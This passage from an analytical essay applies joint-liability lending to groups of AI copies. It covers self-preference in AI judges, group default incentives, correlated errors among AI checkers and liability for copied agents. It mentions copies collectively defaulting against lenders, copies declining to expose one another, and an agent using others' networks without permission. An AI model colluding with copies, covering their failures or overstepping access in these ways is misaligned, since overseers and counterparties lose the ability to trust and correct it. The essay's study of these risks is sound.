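Other evidence suggests that models do not generally favour their own style. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models wrote the AI descriptions and made the choices. They strongly preferred AI writing, and every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time. But a model chose its own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from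 their general appeal and the model's general preference for AI text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study could reliably detect a preference of about 3.4 points or more.

These results are compatible if models favour their own judgments more than their own prose. Writing a medical answer or a program involves judging what is right, while a product description presents given facts. Żatuchin makes a similar point about an older experiment in which models preferred background text they had written, since that text also restated what they already believed.

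None of these tests involved shared liability. The judges received no penalty for approving bad work and no reward for finding faults in it. A copy that was liable for its partner's failure might check more carefully, but extra effort does not help much with a mistake it cannot recognise.

### Penalties for partners with one purse

Suppose five copies share all their money. A fine of 500 pesos on one of them costs the group 500 pesos, whoever officially owes it. Making the other four liable gives them no new reason to care about the fine. Joint liability only lets the lender collect from their accounts if the fined copy's account is empty.

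Refusing future loans works differently, because copies can replace one another. Suppose each of the five owes 1,000 pesos and has the money to pay, but three future loans would fund all the work the group has. If the lender cuts off only defaulters, the group can keep 2,000 pesos by defaulting on two loans and lose nothing it needs. If the lender cuts off everyone after any default, the result depends on how much the group values future credit:

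| Total value of future credit to the group | Loans repaid if only defaulters lose credit | Loans repaid if one default cuts off everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 pesos | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4,000 pesos | 3 of 5 | None |

In the second row, the group would have to pay 5,000 pesos to keep credit worth 4,000, so it defaults on everything. This resembles Besley and Coate's result that joint liability can prevent some defaults but can also cause default on a loan that a borrower would otherwise have repaid. In this example, the group defaults without any disagreement or failure to coordinate.

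Copies would also find it hard to punish each other. If they share their money, they gain or lose together, so none of them has the separate grievance that leads to social sanctions in Besley and Coate's model. Even copies with separate money might excuse a partner who defaults, because they would have done the same. A copy that expects to be deleted that night, as the copies Shulman describes might, has little reason to care about losing its own future loans and would repay only for the group's sake.

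*Evolution of cooperation with joint liability* (Wang, Su and Wang, 2021) shows how much peer punishment can depend on differences between borrowers. In the model, some borrowers default, some repay, and some repay and pay to fine defaulters. Borrowers tend to copy whoever is doing best. In a large population where success influences imitation only weakly, repayment prevails without joint liability only if the fine exceeds the cost of punishing by more than four times the loan. If the lender stops lending to everyone after one default, the fine only has to exceed the cost of punishing. But fresh copies are all the same type. If they are defaulters, none of them can impose the fine unless a member begins to behave differently.

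Copies may also default together without influencing each other. In Kolar and Krishna, borrowers stopped paying after watching their neighbours or hearing an order to stop. Copies in separate villages could each decide to default on the same day, independently. Spreading its loans across 1,000 groups of copies might therefore do little to protect a lender.

The same connection could make copies more reliable if lenders treat a default by one as evidence about all of them. A mind with a million copies could then lose far more from a bad reputation than any villager, even without a joint-liability clause. But this works only if lenders can tell which copies come from the same mind and the copies care about the group's future reputation.

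Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) discuss this problem for legal liability in *How to Count AIs*. In one example, an AI agent makes 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and at least one of the AI systems involved uses other people's networks without permission. The copies began alike but have different tasks and memories, so a court would have to decide whether it was dealing with one agent or 18. Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty deters an AI agent only if it sets back that agent's own goals.

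One proposal is a company called an "A-corp", owned by humans and run by AI agents. It would hold money and computing power and pay damages from them. Agents that needed those resources would have a reason to keep out members whose goals differed and to prevent harm that could lead to a fine. The company would in effect be a single borrower responsible for its own debts, even if thousands of copies worked for it. The proposal depends on the company controlling resources that its agents cannot easily get elsewhere.

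### How far relatives are a guide

Family groups are the nearest human comparison to groups of copies. In Thailand, groups with more relatives repaid less well, which suggests caution about relying on copies to discipline each other. Relatives often care about each other and depend on the same income, but they usually differ in skill and knowledge, so a sister may spot a mistake that the borrower missed. Fresh copies are less likely to catch each other's mistakes, so the evidence from family groups may understate the risk of shared error.

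The comparison with relatives may also overstate the risk of free-riding among copies. Relatives in a lending group can have separate money and still be too fond of each other to punish a default. If copies share both money and goals, they have no reason to exploit each other. A lender would then need to worry more about the group acting against the lender's interests than about members neglecting one another.

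Recommending a copy also differs from recommending a relative. When people in Kolkata and South Africa stood to gain from a good referral, they brought fewer relatives, probably because they knew other people who were more suitable. A fresh copy has the same abilities and weaknesses as the original, so recommending one would be a good choice only if the original was capable.

A lender can also usually count and exclude a family's members, but if it excludes one copy, the group may be able to make another within minutes. A rule like Grameen's against close relatives would be useless against copies unless the lender could trace them to a common origin.

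### Conditions for a useful group of copies

The lending models and the tests of AI judgment suggest some conditions under which a group of copies could give useful guarantees, but no one has tested those conditions together.

At least some evidence about each member should come from outside the group. A lender could compare a copy's account of its work with payment records, or ask a customer whether the goods arrived. Asking the other copies is a poor substitute. Even payments for honesty like those in Amravati might fail, because copies could give the same convenient answer without discussing it. Cross-reporting might also fail if the copies shared their money, because none would gain by exposing another.

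Checkers should be accurate as well as independent. Gorbett and colleagues studied pairs drawn from 15 AI models that judged the same true and false claims. They recorded the models' answers and also used simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The researchers' formula helps explain why. If two checkers each err 20% of the time, the same drop in correlation reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Cutting each checker's error rate to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 6.8%.

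Lenders can measure shared errors by giving potential checkers cases with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a partial test for cases where nobody knows the answer. The lender asks each checker about a claim and its opposite, such as "this shop made a profit" and "this shop did not make a profit". If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error. In the experiments, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It cannot detect a shared error when both checkers accept a false claim and reject its opposite.

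Adding different minds to a group can help much more than adding copies. In the example of the five vouchers, replacing one copy with an equally accurate outsider whose errors are independent reduces the chance that all five are wrong from 20% to 4%. A second outsider reduces it to 0.8%. Letting copies gain different experience may also help, but the longer they live apart, the less a lender can rely on earlier tests of their motives. Shulman's method of regularly replacing copies with fresh ones protects against changing goals, but it also preserves the original's blind spots.

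Outsiders would need protection if they had to guarantee copies' loans. Suppose an outsider joins a borrowing group with four copies that each fail 10% of the time. If the copies' outcomes are independent, all four fail in one round out of 10,000. If they always fail together, the outsider faces four unpaid loans in one round out of ten. The average number of failures is the same, but the outsider is much less likely to be able to pay. The lender could cap the guarantee or count all four copies as one partner.

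Penalties should also apply to something the group needs and cannot replace by making another copy. A lender could hold a deposit from the group or limit its total credit, and lend more only as the whole group repays. If the copies share their money, it may be simpler to treat them as a single borrower with several projects and count their promises to repay as one, no matter how many copies sign.
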